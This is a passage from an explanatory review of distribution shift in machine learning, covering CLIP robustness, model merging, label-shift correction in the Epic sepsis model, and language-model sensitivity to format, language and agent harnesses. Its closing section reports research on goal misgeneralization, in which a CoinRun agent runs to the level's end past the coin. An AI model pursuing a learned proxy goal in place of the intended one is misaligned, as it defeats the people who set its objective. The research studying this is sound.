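where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy after the shift, and β is the accuracy that the line predicts. By the ImageNetV2 formula above, a model with 75% on ImageNet should score about 63% on the new test set. If it scores 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

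A model with high effective robustness can still be a poor choice, because a method may lower both accuracies while moving the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the plain change in acc₂, which they call relative robustness.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that most methods meant to improve robustness did not help on natural shifts, which are shifts between sets of unaltered photographs. Robustness to artificial noise and blur predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. A network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness across datasets, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection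 lost 0.23 points.

CLIP was the first large exception. It learns to match images with their captions, so it can classify an image by comparing it with a description of each class, without training on labelled examples of the task. With this zero-shot method, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts.

Most of this advantage disappeared after CLIP's developers trained an output layer on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and rose noticeably only on ImageNetV2, the test set most similar to ImageNet. The advantage also shrank steadily as the developers used more ImageNet examples. Training only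 the output layer can therefore reduce robustness, even though it leaves the features unchanged, if the untuned model already has a good way to classify. However, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet are less robust than the originals but still clearly more robust than ordinary ImageNet models.

The robustness gain is also limited to some kinds of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms it for natural shifts but finds CLIP generally no more robust than standard models on the other kinds it tested.

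### Varied data or familiar data?

Researchers disagree about why CLIP did so well. It differed from earlier models in several ways, including its captions, training objective and data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tried to separate these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one model on the photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with class labels. Both followed roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so captions alone do not produce robustness. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's gain almost entirely to its more diverse training images.

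But diverse web images may include the test conditions, in which case the tests are not out-of-distribution for CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with black-and-white sketches in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). From about 200 million training images, they removed the 8.3 million that were more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet photograph was. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, compared with 50.2% for one trained on all the images. The trend among ImageNet models predicted only about 14%, so near-copies explain little of CLIP's gain.

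This still left many other drawings in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the researchers had removed similar sketches of dogs but not sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Using it, they found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of a similarly filtered training set. They then built a training set of 57 million images that contained only photographs, and CLIP models trained on it did markedly worse on renditions.

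The two studies are compatible. CLIP did not need to see the test images themselves, but a significant part of its performance came from having seen other images in the same style. Pretraining therefore helps most when its data include conditions like those of the target. CLIP's poor result on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, also fits this explanation. It scored only 88%, below a simple classifier working on raw pixels, and its developers found almost no similar images in its training data.

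ImageNet pretraining also helps unevenly. Miller and colleagues found that it changed the linear relationship between accuracy in the original context and accuracy in the new one for wildlife cameras at new locations, but not for satellite images. They suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints prepare a model for new camera positions, whereas satellite images are always taken from above.

Newer pretrained models still have this problem. The pathology models tested in 2025 were still sensitive to the make of the scanner, and the Prithvi crop model tested in 2026 did badly on images from outside the growing season. Buyers should find out whether the pretraining data covered the conditions in which they plan to use the model, since even a large dataset can lack them.

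### Averaging old and new weights

When the pretrained model already works, developers can fine-tune it and then move part of the way back. WiSE-FT, a method designed for models such as CLIP, averages each weight before and after fine-tuning:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

Here θ₀ are the pretrained weights and θ₁ are the fine-tuned weights. Setting λ to 0 gives the pretrained model, and 1 gives the fine-tuned model. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either model.

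Averaging two models can produce one that is better than either if they make different mistakes. Suppose the right answer is again a + b, the old model underestimates a by 20%, and the new model underestimates b by 20%. In a linear model, the halfway average underestimates both by 10%. If a and b vary independently and by the same amount, the average has half the mean squared error of either model. The effect of averaging deep networks is less predictable, so developers have to test several values of λ, ideally on data from both the old and the new context.

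Practitioners can also treat layers differently. They can fine-tune only selected layers and freeze the rest, which amounts to setting λ = 0 for the frozen layers. The choice of layers should depend on the shift. A new sensor that changes brightness and contrast alters the first layers' inputs, so it makes sense to adjust those layers, while a new set of classes may need only a new output layer. Another option is to fine-tune every layer and increase λ from the early layers to the late ones, since early layers tend to hold more general features.

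### Merging models for several tasks or sensors

The same arithmetic can combine several fine-tuned models, provided they started from the same pretrained one. de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Task Alignment*, write the general form as

θ = θ₀ + Σ λₜ φ(θₜ − θ₀)

where θₜ is the model tuned for task t, λₜ is its share, and φ is an optional step that removes changes likely to conflict. With one tuned model and no such step, this is the average above.

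Merging saves memory but lowers accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy of CLIP models on 8 or 20 classification tasks. "Simple merging" adds up the changes from each task, giving every task the same weight.

| | Small model, 8 tasks | Small model, 20 tasks | Large model, 8 tasks | Large model, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48.3 | 56.1 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| Simple merging | 71.1 | 62.6 | 84.9 | 76.0 |
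| A separate tuned model for each task | 92.8 | 91.3 | 95.8 | 94.7 |

With 20 tasks, the small merged model kept less than a fifth of the improvement from fine-tuning, while the large one kept about two thirds with 8 tasks. More elaborate methods do better, and one reached 85.8% with the small model on 8 tasks.

The shares λₜ are hard to choose if testing each candidate requires training a new output stage. de Jorge and colleagues instead choose the shares that keep the merged model's features closest to those of each tuned model, using 128 unlabelled images per task. For simple merging, this gave an average accuracy of 72.5%, compared with 72.7% when they chose the shares by measuring accuracy.

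They also used the method to merge models tuned on four LiDAR datasets, which were recorded with different scanners and labelled with different classes. After merging, they trained a separate output layer for each dataset. A company with several kinds of scanner could therefore use one shared network instead of one for each. But it would still need labelled data from every scanner, including any it added later, to tune the original models.

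## Changes in class frequencies and local practice

Two hospitals can use the same scanners and software but differ in how common a disease is among their patients and how their doctors treat it. A model moved from one to the other may rank patients by risk as well as before, but its probabilities may be wrong and most of its alarms may be false.

### Good rankings and bad alarms

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank cases. Calibration is the agreement between its predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model predicts a 30% risk for each of 200 patients and only 20 fall ill, it is badly calibrated for that group, even if almost everyone it ranked lower stayed well.

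The AUC measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The sizes of the two groups don't affect this comparison, so pure label shift leaves the AUC unchanged. The same is true of sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease who trigger an alarm, and specificity, the share of patients without it who don't.

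The share of alarms that are right (the positive predictive value) changes with how common the condition is. If a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% keeps those rates when it moves from a specialist clinic to a general one, a smaller share of its alarms will be right if fewer patients there have the condition.

| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic | General clinic |
|---|---|---|
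| Patients with the disease | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 14% |

Staff at the general clinic would check about seven patients for every one who has the disease. To restore the 67% at the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

### Correcting the probabilities

If only the class frequencies have changed, the correction is simple. In Bayes' rule, label shift changes the class frequency P(y) but not P(x|y), so it is enough to replace the old frequency with the new one and rescale the results to add up to 1:

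Pₜ(y|x) = w(y) Pₛ(y|x) / Σₖ w(k) Pₛ(k|x), where w(y) = Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y)

Suppose that the model gives a patient at the general clinic a 50% probability of having the disease. The ratio of new to old frequency is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1 for patients with the disease and 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225 for those without it:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.225) ≈ 7.5%

The correction lowers a stated 90% to about 42%. With two classes, it multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, here about 0.082, so the patients' ranking stays the same. A clinic that wants an alarm only when the disease is more likely than not would have to set the alarm at an uncorrected score of about 92%. The clinic would have fewer false alarms but miss more patients, because the correction adds no new information about who is ill. The correction assumes that the model was well calibrated in its original context.

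### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

A clinic that has just installed a model often doesn't know how common the disease is among its patients. It can't find out by counting alarms, because in the example 11.4% of patients trigger one but only 2% have the disease. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a way to estimate the disease's true frequency from the alarm rate and the model's known error rates.

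On labelled data from the source domain, developers measure how often the model gives each answer ŷ for each true class y. On unlabelled data from the target domain, they count how often it gives each answer. Under label shift, the error rates carry over, so

Pₜ(ŷ) = Σ Pₛ(ŷ|y) Pₜ(y)

The only unknowns are the new class frequencies Pₜ(y), and there is one equation for each possible answer. With two classes, the solution is

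new frequency = (share of alarms − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

which gives (11.4% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 2%. The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, because the method accounts for its errors. Developers can also use the ratios w(y) to weight the old training examples and retrain the model for its new context.

Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimates approach the true frequencies as the amount of data grows, under three conditions. Each class must look the same in the target data as in the source data, the source data must include every class found in the target, and the model's answers must distinguish the classes. If a model gives pneumonia and bronchitis patients the same answers equally often, its answers contain no information about how common each disease is.

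The first condition is the hardest to check, and small violations matter when the disease is rare. If specificity at the general clinic were 88% instead of 90%, 13.4% of patients would trigger an alarm and the formula would give a frequency of 4.8%, more than double the true 2%. If specificity were 92%, the estimate would be negative. Chance alone gives the estimate a margin of error of almost three percentage points either way with 1,000 unlabelled patients, and about 0.9 points with 10,000. A clinic with few patients may learn more by checking the diagnoses of a random sample.

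### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (2022).

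In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model independently on the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which only about 12% involved sepsis, and it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

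Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would reduce false positives. That is true, but the model would then also have missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases.

A different sepsis rate cannot by itself explain the low AUC. One likely cause is that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Another likely cause is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the model could partly detect the doctors' suspicions, much like the X-ray models that detected chest drains.

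A study of nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. If so, P(x|y) differs between hospitals, and correcting for label shift is not enough. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests of this first version of the model.

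Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. To compare the sites, the researchers chose the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

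| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old one had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were correct. But the sites still needed very different thresholds after fine-tuning.

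Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of Michigan's alarms were correct, because its patients without sepsis triggered alarms four times as often. More of MetroHealth's cases began in the emergency department, and the researchers think the model recognises these more easily than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay.

These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers counted every score above the threshold, they found that staff would have had to check 21 to 35 of them to find one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeated alerts reduces the workload but doesn't make each alert more accurate.

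The accuracy figures may also be too high, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The sepsis rate did not change when the hospitals switched to the new version, which is some evidence against a large effect, but they had already been using alerts from the old version.

### When the same data come to mean something else

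In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts. EHRIntelligence reports that this was three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived, and that nurses had complained of too many alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Fever had been a useful sign of sepsis, but many patients now had a fever because of COVID-19.

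The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the same problem at other hospitals. Alerts rose significantly across the 24 hospitals, even though they had fewer patients. A count of alerts does not show how many were false, so the evidence that they were spurious comes mainly from Michigan.

Patients without bacterial sepsis now looked different, which violates the first of Lipton and colleagues' conditions. The extra alerts would have inflated their method's estimate of how common sepsis was, and a correction based on that estimate would have raised every patient's probability. Switching the model off was safer than recalibrating it this way.

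Treatment and record-keeping can change the meaning of data without any new disease. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* collects examples:

- When US authorities introduced new billing codes and payment groups for sepsis, diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, while reported mortality among these patients fell. This is what one would expect if hospitals had started to record milder cases. A model's developers could mistake it for label shift, but the remedy is to define sepsis by clinical signs that do not depend on billing.
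- In one study, the time at which a doctor ordered a laboratory test was more useful to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of tests. If a hospital starts ordering such a test routinely, the order no longer signals that a doctor is worried. The model then needs different inputs or retraining on newer data.
- A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital changed its record software, which stored identical measurements differently. Changing how the inputs were prepared allowed the model to work with both systems.

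Local practice also determines whether a model receives usable data. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines the use of Google's eye-screening system in eleven Thai clinics. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they could not fully darken, and the system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Neither the system's accuracy on good images nor a correction for disease frequency could have helped patients whose images were rejected. The clinics needed better conditions for photography, or a system that could grade the images their nurses were able to take.

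### Similar complication rates, different calibration

A model's predicted probabilities can be wrong at a new hospital even when the outcome is about as common as before. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) studied 35,702 adults at three Japanese hospitals. They trained models on two hospitals and tested them on the third, doing this for each hospital in turn. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital or have another major complication, such as an infection, within 30 days of surgery. Between 9.7% and 11.8% of patients did.

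The best models used data from before, during and shortly after surgery, and ranked patients fairly well, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.82. To measure calibration, the researchers compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the observed frequency = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability

With perfect calibration, a = 0 and b = 1. For one of the tree-based models, pooled over the three hospitals, a was −0.30 and b was 0.875. If the researchers estimated a and b together, as is usual, a predicted probability of 10% was about right, but one of 50% corresponded to an actual frequency of only about 43%.

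The error differed between hospitals. At the smallest, a logistic regression model had a = 0.58 and b = 1.24, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 64%. Complications were slightly rarer there than at the other two hospitals, so the correction for label shift would have lowered the prediction from 50% to about 46%, making the error worse.

Models trained on patients from all three hospitals up to 2023 were still well calibrated on patients from 2024 and early 2025, so time alone did not cause this problem. The hospitals differed in their patients' ages, their mix of operations and the fluids given during surgery, but the study does not establish which of these differences mattered.

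Local practice could have affected both the inputs and the labels. Patients with a larger fluid balance during surgery got higher risk scores, and the median balance was 1,050 ml at the largest hospital but 785 and 855 ml at the others. If anaesthetists' habits partly explain this difference, the same balance could mean different risks at different hospitals. The researchers also counted a patient as infected if doctors prescribed antibiotics for at least 72 hours after surgery, excluding preventive use. A hospital where doctors prescribe longer courses would therefore record more infections among identical patients, and 89% of the recorded outcomes included an infection.

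Nishino and colleagues recommend recalibrating the models at each hospital, for instance by estimating a and b from local outcomes. This requires labelled cases, but usually far fewer than retraining does. With two classes, the correction for label shift changes only a and leaves the slope b at 1, so it could not have corrected the slope at any of these hospitals. All three belong to one academic network, so differences between unrelated hospitals may be larger.

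Simple risk scores have the same problem. Libnanews describes a 2019 test of a British surgical risk score on 360,140 patients in New Zealand. The score had an AUC of 0.906, but the researchers judged its predicted probabilities inadequate for their population.

### Information missing from the record

Recalibration can make a model right on average but still wrong about individual patients, if its inputs omit something that distinguishes them. Suppose 80% of patients with a car attend a follow-up appointment, but only 30% of those without one do, and the records don't show who has a car. In a city where 90% of patients have a car, the model learns to predict 75% for everyone. In a rural area where half have one, average attendance is 55%. Recalibration would lower the prediction to 55%, but each patient there has either an 80% or a 30% chance of attending. To distinguish between them, the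 clinic would have to ask patients about transport and add their answers to the model's inputs.

*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025; journal version in *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) calls such mistakes contextual errors, meaning outputs that look appropriate given the medical record but are flawed because context is missing or misunderstood. In one example, a patient comes to the emergency department with severe symptoms and has never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. Reminding the patient to book an appointment is the obvious advice, but it achieves little if the patient lives far from the clinic, has no childcare or cannot take time off work.

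Their other examples include problems that need different remedies. One is an international risk score that gives similar patients different results depending on where they live. These differences are correct if they reflect how common the disease is in each place, and correcting for label shift would produce them. They are errors if the score has merely picked up regional or demographic patterns with no clinical justification. Treatment guidelines can also depend on place. The World Health Organization recommends preventive tuberculosis treatment for people with HIV where tuberculosis is common, but doctors still debate when to start it, partly because the risk varies by region.

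Li and colleagues propose "context-switching" models, which would adjust to a new specialty, population or set of available data during use, without retraining. Such a model might look up local guidelines or rely on laboratory results when a scan is missing. They argue that fine-tuning for every setting is impractical because it requires curated data and can worsen performance on other tasks.

The paper is an argument illustrated with hypothetical patients, so it doesn't measure how common contextual errors are or how many of them context-switching would prevent. Looking up local information also works only if someone has recorded it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that good data are especially hard to obtain for patients from marginalised groups and poor regions, and for speakers of less common languages. Even a model with access to every guideline in the country could lack information about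 an individual patient, such as whether they can reach the clinic.

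## Language models and agents in unfamiliar settings

The models described so far mostly do one job, and their developers can usually list the hospitals, cameras or months the training data came from. The training context of a large language model is much harder to define. The model first learns to predict text from much of the internet. Developers then train it on chosen tasks, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's successful attempts.

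### What counts as the training context

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on one of its models, describes this second stage. Each training task combines a problem, an environment and a system that checks the result. For general office tasks, DeepSeek builds tools that copy the input formats and behaviour of real business software. For programming, it turns public code repositories and its employees' coding sessions into self-contained exercises. The model practises these in several harnesses. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that presents tools to a model, runs the commands it writes and returns the results.

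The training context includes both text and environments. A model may have been trained on thousands of pages about a program without ever operating it.

It is hard to tell what lies outside this context, because developers rarely publish all their training text and similarity is a matter of degree. In the CLIP experiments, removing near-copies of the test sketches still left many other drawings in the training data. Comparing two sets of prompts is even harder, as Sculley and colleagues argued. DeepSeek tests its base models by measuring how well they predict its internal documents and private code, which were never public. But private code can resemble public code, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on a model they can access only through its public interface.

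Researchers therefore usually change one feature of a task, keep the rest the same and compare the scores. The difference measures how sensitive a model is to the change, but it doesn't show that the new version was missing from the model's training data.

### Wording and format

Changing a question's layout is covariate shift because the right answer stays the same. Older language models could be extremely sensitive to such changes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes tests from 2024 in which small formatting changes shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median was only 6.4.

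Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find large effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) examined where such losses come from. It tested four models on seven tasks, using five "wrappers", which are instructions meant to change only the format of the answer. This produced 140,000 answers, an average of 1,000 for each combination of model, task and wrapper. The researchers padded the prompts to a fixed number of characters so that differences in length would not distort the comparison. They then measured how much each model's accuracy and the share of its answers that the scoring program could read varied between wrappers.

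Some models were much more sensitive to format than others, and answers that the scoring program couldn't read accounted for much of the difference in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in either of two formats. If the program can read 95% of its answers in one format and 60% in the other, the model scores 76% and 48%. A person reading the answers might hardly notice the change, but software that expects a particular format would often fail.

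Prompt formatting also affects more capable models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which formatting mattered less to GPT-4 than to GPT-3.5, but still mattered. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites another in which the larger of two Llama 2 chat models varied slightly more between prompts than the smaller one. These models are far behind the best of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how much formatting affects current systems.

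Rewording a prompt can also change which model scores best. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, paraphrasing the instructions changed the ranking of 20 models tested on 39 tasks. A buyer who compares two models with a single prompt may therefore choose the one that happens to suit that prompt.

### Language

Translation changes every word of a question but, if done well, not the answer. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) gave models the same medical questions in both languages. Every model was less accurate in Swedish, but the gap depended heavily on whether the model reasoned in writing before answering. Six of the models could work either way:

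| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between English and Swedish, six models | 6.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Largest gap, all models tested | 12.4 points | 2.7 points |

Reasoning improved performance more in Swedish than in English in all six models, by 1.5 to 8.7 points. Larger models also tended to have smaller gaps between the two languages. But Swedish is related to English and has plenty of text online, so this is weak evidence about languages with little training text.

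*mmPISA-bench* (2026) covers more languages but only two models. It used school test questions that people had translated into 43 languages. Accuracy varied fairly little between languages. Machine translations did not lower accuracy, so awkward wording seems to have done little harm.

One reason for these good results may be that many models reason in English whatever the language of the question. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language in models such as QwQ-32B. When the models reasoned in the question's language, they were much less accurate in other languages than in English. The gap was smaller when they reasoned in English. Avoiding English lowered accuracy more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the school-level mathematics of MGSM.

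Some multilingual scores are hard to interpret because a model can reason in English and answer in another language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that GLM-4.7 answered in the requested language 87–100% of the time but reasoned in English 92–100% of the time. To solve a translated mathematics problem this way, a model has to understand the question but write very little in the other language. Its score is good evidence that it can solve such problems for a Swedish or Thai user, but doesn't show much about how well it can draft letters in those languages.

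### Subject area

The effect of an unfamiliar subject is harder to isolate, because a question about law has no exact counterpart in chemistry. Both models tested in *mmPISA-bench* did better on reading comprehension than on mathematics, but the mathematics questions may have been harder.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues separated difficulty from unfamiliarity in climate models by comparing each model with one trained on the target season. The equivalent for language models would be to train a second model with much more material on the subject being tested, which is far more expensive than retraining a small climate emulator. A low score in one subject is a reason not to rely on the model there, whatever the cause, but without that comparison it doesn't establish that the training data lacked that subject.

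### Did every model fail on autumn?

*TimeSpot*, the photograph test mentioned earlier, reports in its breakdown by season that all ten models score 0% on autumn, but its own totals contradict this. It attributes the zeros to a fundamental weakness in recognising seasonal changes in vegetation and colour. The table uses the results for GPT-5-mini, with the number of correct answers calculated from the percentages.

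| Season | Photographs | Reported accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 335 | 43.58% | 146 |
| Summer | 400 | 78.95% | 316 |
| Autumn | 399 | 0% | 0 |
| Winter | 321 | 60.31% | 194 |
| Reported total | 1,455 | 58.43% | 850 |

GPT-5-mini's correct answers for the four seasons add up to only 656, or 45%. To reach the reported total, it must have been right on about 194 autumn photographs, or 49%. The same calculation gives an autumn accuracy between 23% and 49% for nine of the ten models. For the tenth, o4-mini, it gives about 410 correct answers on 399 photographs, so at least one of that model's other figures must be wrong too.

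A mismatch of labels is the likely cause. The dataset uses "Fall", but the results column is headed "Autumn". The model that marked the answers was told to treat the two words as equivalent, so the overall scores could be right even if a later script looked for photographs labelled "Autumn" and found none. The zeros and the totals cannot both be correct, but this explanation is an inference.

The definition of the seasons also makes autumn difficult. *TimeSpot* uses meteorological seasons, so in the northern hemisphere autumn starts on 1 September, when many trees are still green. September has 146 photographs, more than any month except August. Another 274 photographs, from all seasons, were taken in tropical climates, where spring and autumn may look much the same. Still, geology and geography graduates named the right season 87% of the time, so most of the photographs contain useful clues.

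With the corrected figures, autumn looks about as hard as spring, where the models scored between 19% and 44% and random guessing would give 25%. Summer scores were much higher, but a model that answers "summer" whenever it is unsure will get most summer photographs right and many others wrong. The results are therefore evidence that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, were unreliable at naming seasons, not that autumn was missing from their training data.

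### Tools and harnesses

Changing an agent's harness can greatly affect its performance even if the model and the tasks stay the same. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the HAL leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the SWE-Agent harness and 34% with HAL Generalist, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. But SWE-Agent was made for programming, and a general-purpose harness may offer any model less suitable tools, so gaps like these reflect both the quality of the harness and the model's familiarity with it.

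Two tests from late 2026 found smaller effects. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on 58 chains of programming requests and compared mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness, with Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi. None of the three alternatives raised any model's success rate, and the rate clearly fell in five of the twelve comparisons. However, between 67% and 90% of chains had the same outcome as under mini-swe-agent. In 139 of the 264 cases where a model failed a chain under both harnesses, it first went wrong at the same request.

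GLM-5.3-Flash was an exception. It broke existing features, which tests were supposed to protect, in 26% of the chains in mini-swe-agent and in 36% to 62% in the other harnesses. A developer who switched harness could therefore see more damage to working code even if the overall success rate hardly changed. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers could not enforce the same total limit on tool time in the other harnesses and limited each call instead.

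*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models with downloadable weights (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) on 642 programming tasks in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools. The mini-swe-agent harness provided a single command-line tool and cut off any command that ran for more than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode added tools for reading, searching and editing files and had no such limit. The harness mainly affected how many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses. How the models spent their time depended more on the model than on the tools.

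Newer models may be less affected by a change of harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of programming tasks depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. These ranges are not strictly comparable, because the second covers two models and fewer harnesses. The harness may also matter more in tasks other than programming. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a test of general assistants, where the harness changed a model's score by up to 28 points.

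A well-known harness may already be familiar to the model. DeepSeek trained its model jointly in OpenCode, Pi and its own harness, and also in several versions of Claude Code. Renaming or regrouping the tools is a cleaner test of how an agent handles an unfamiliar setting, because the agent can still do everything it could before. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to build such a test in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The original version has 13 tools with names such as Go, Take and Heat. The most altered version has five, each with a setting that selects the action. An agent that calls a tool in the old way gets an error message, even if it chose the right action.

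*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) gives examples in which a map tool's name changed from "search_map_coordinates" to "search_for_map_coordinates". A model trained to imitate examples tended to keep using the old name. A model trained by reinforcement learning sometimes used the new name but sometimes made the same mistake. These are individual cases, so they don't establish how common the problem is.

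### Competent action towards the wrong goal

An agent that calls a tool that no longer exists gets nothing done, and the error message makes this loss of competence easy to notice. An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game.

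The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising one route. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. This is a shortcut like the grass behind the cows, but it affects a whole series of actions.

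Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The success rate alone can hide the difference. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a replication in which the agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5% because the coin often lies on the way. Watching the trained agent showed that its goal had misgeneralized, since it would run straight past a coin that it could have collected.

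More varied training largely solved the problem in this game. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find them elsewhere.

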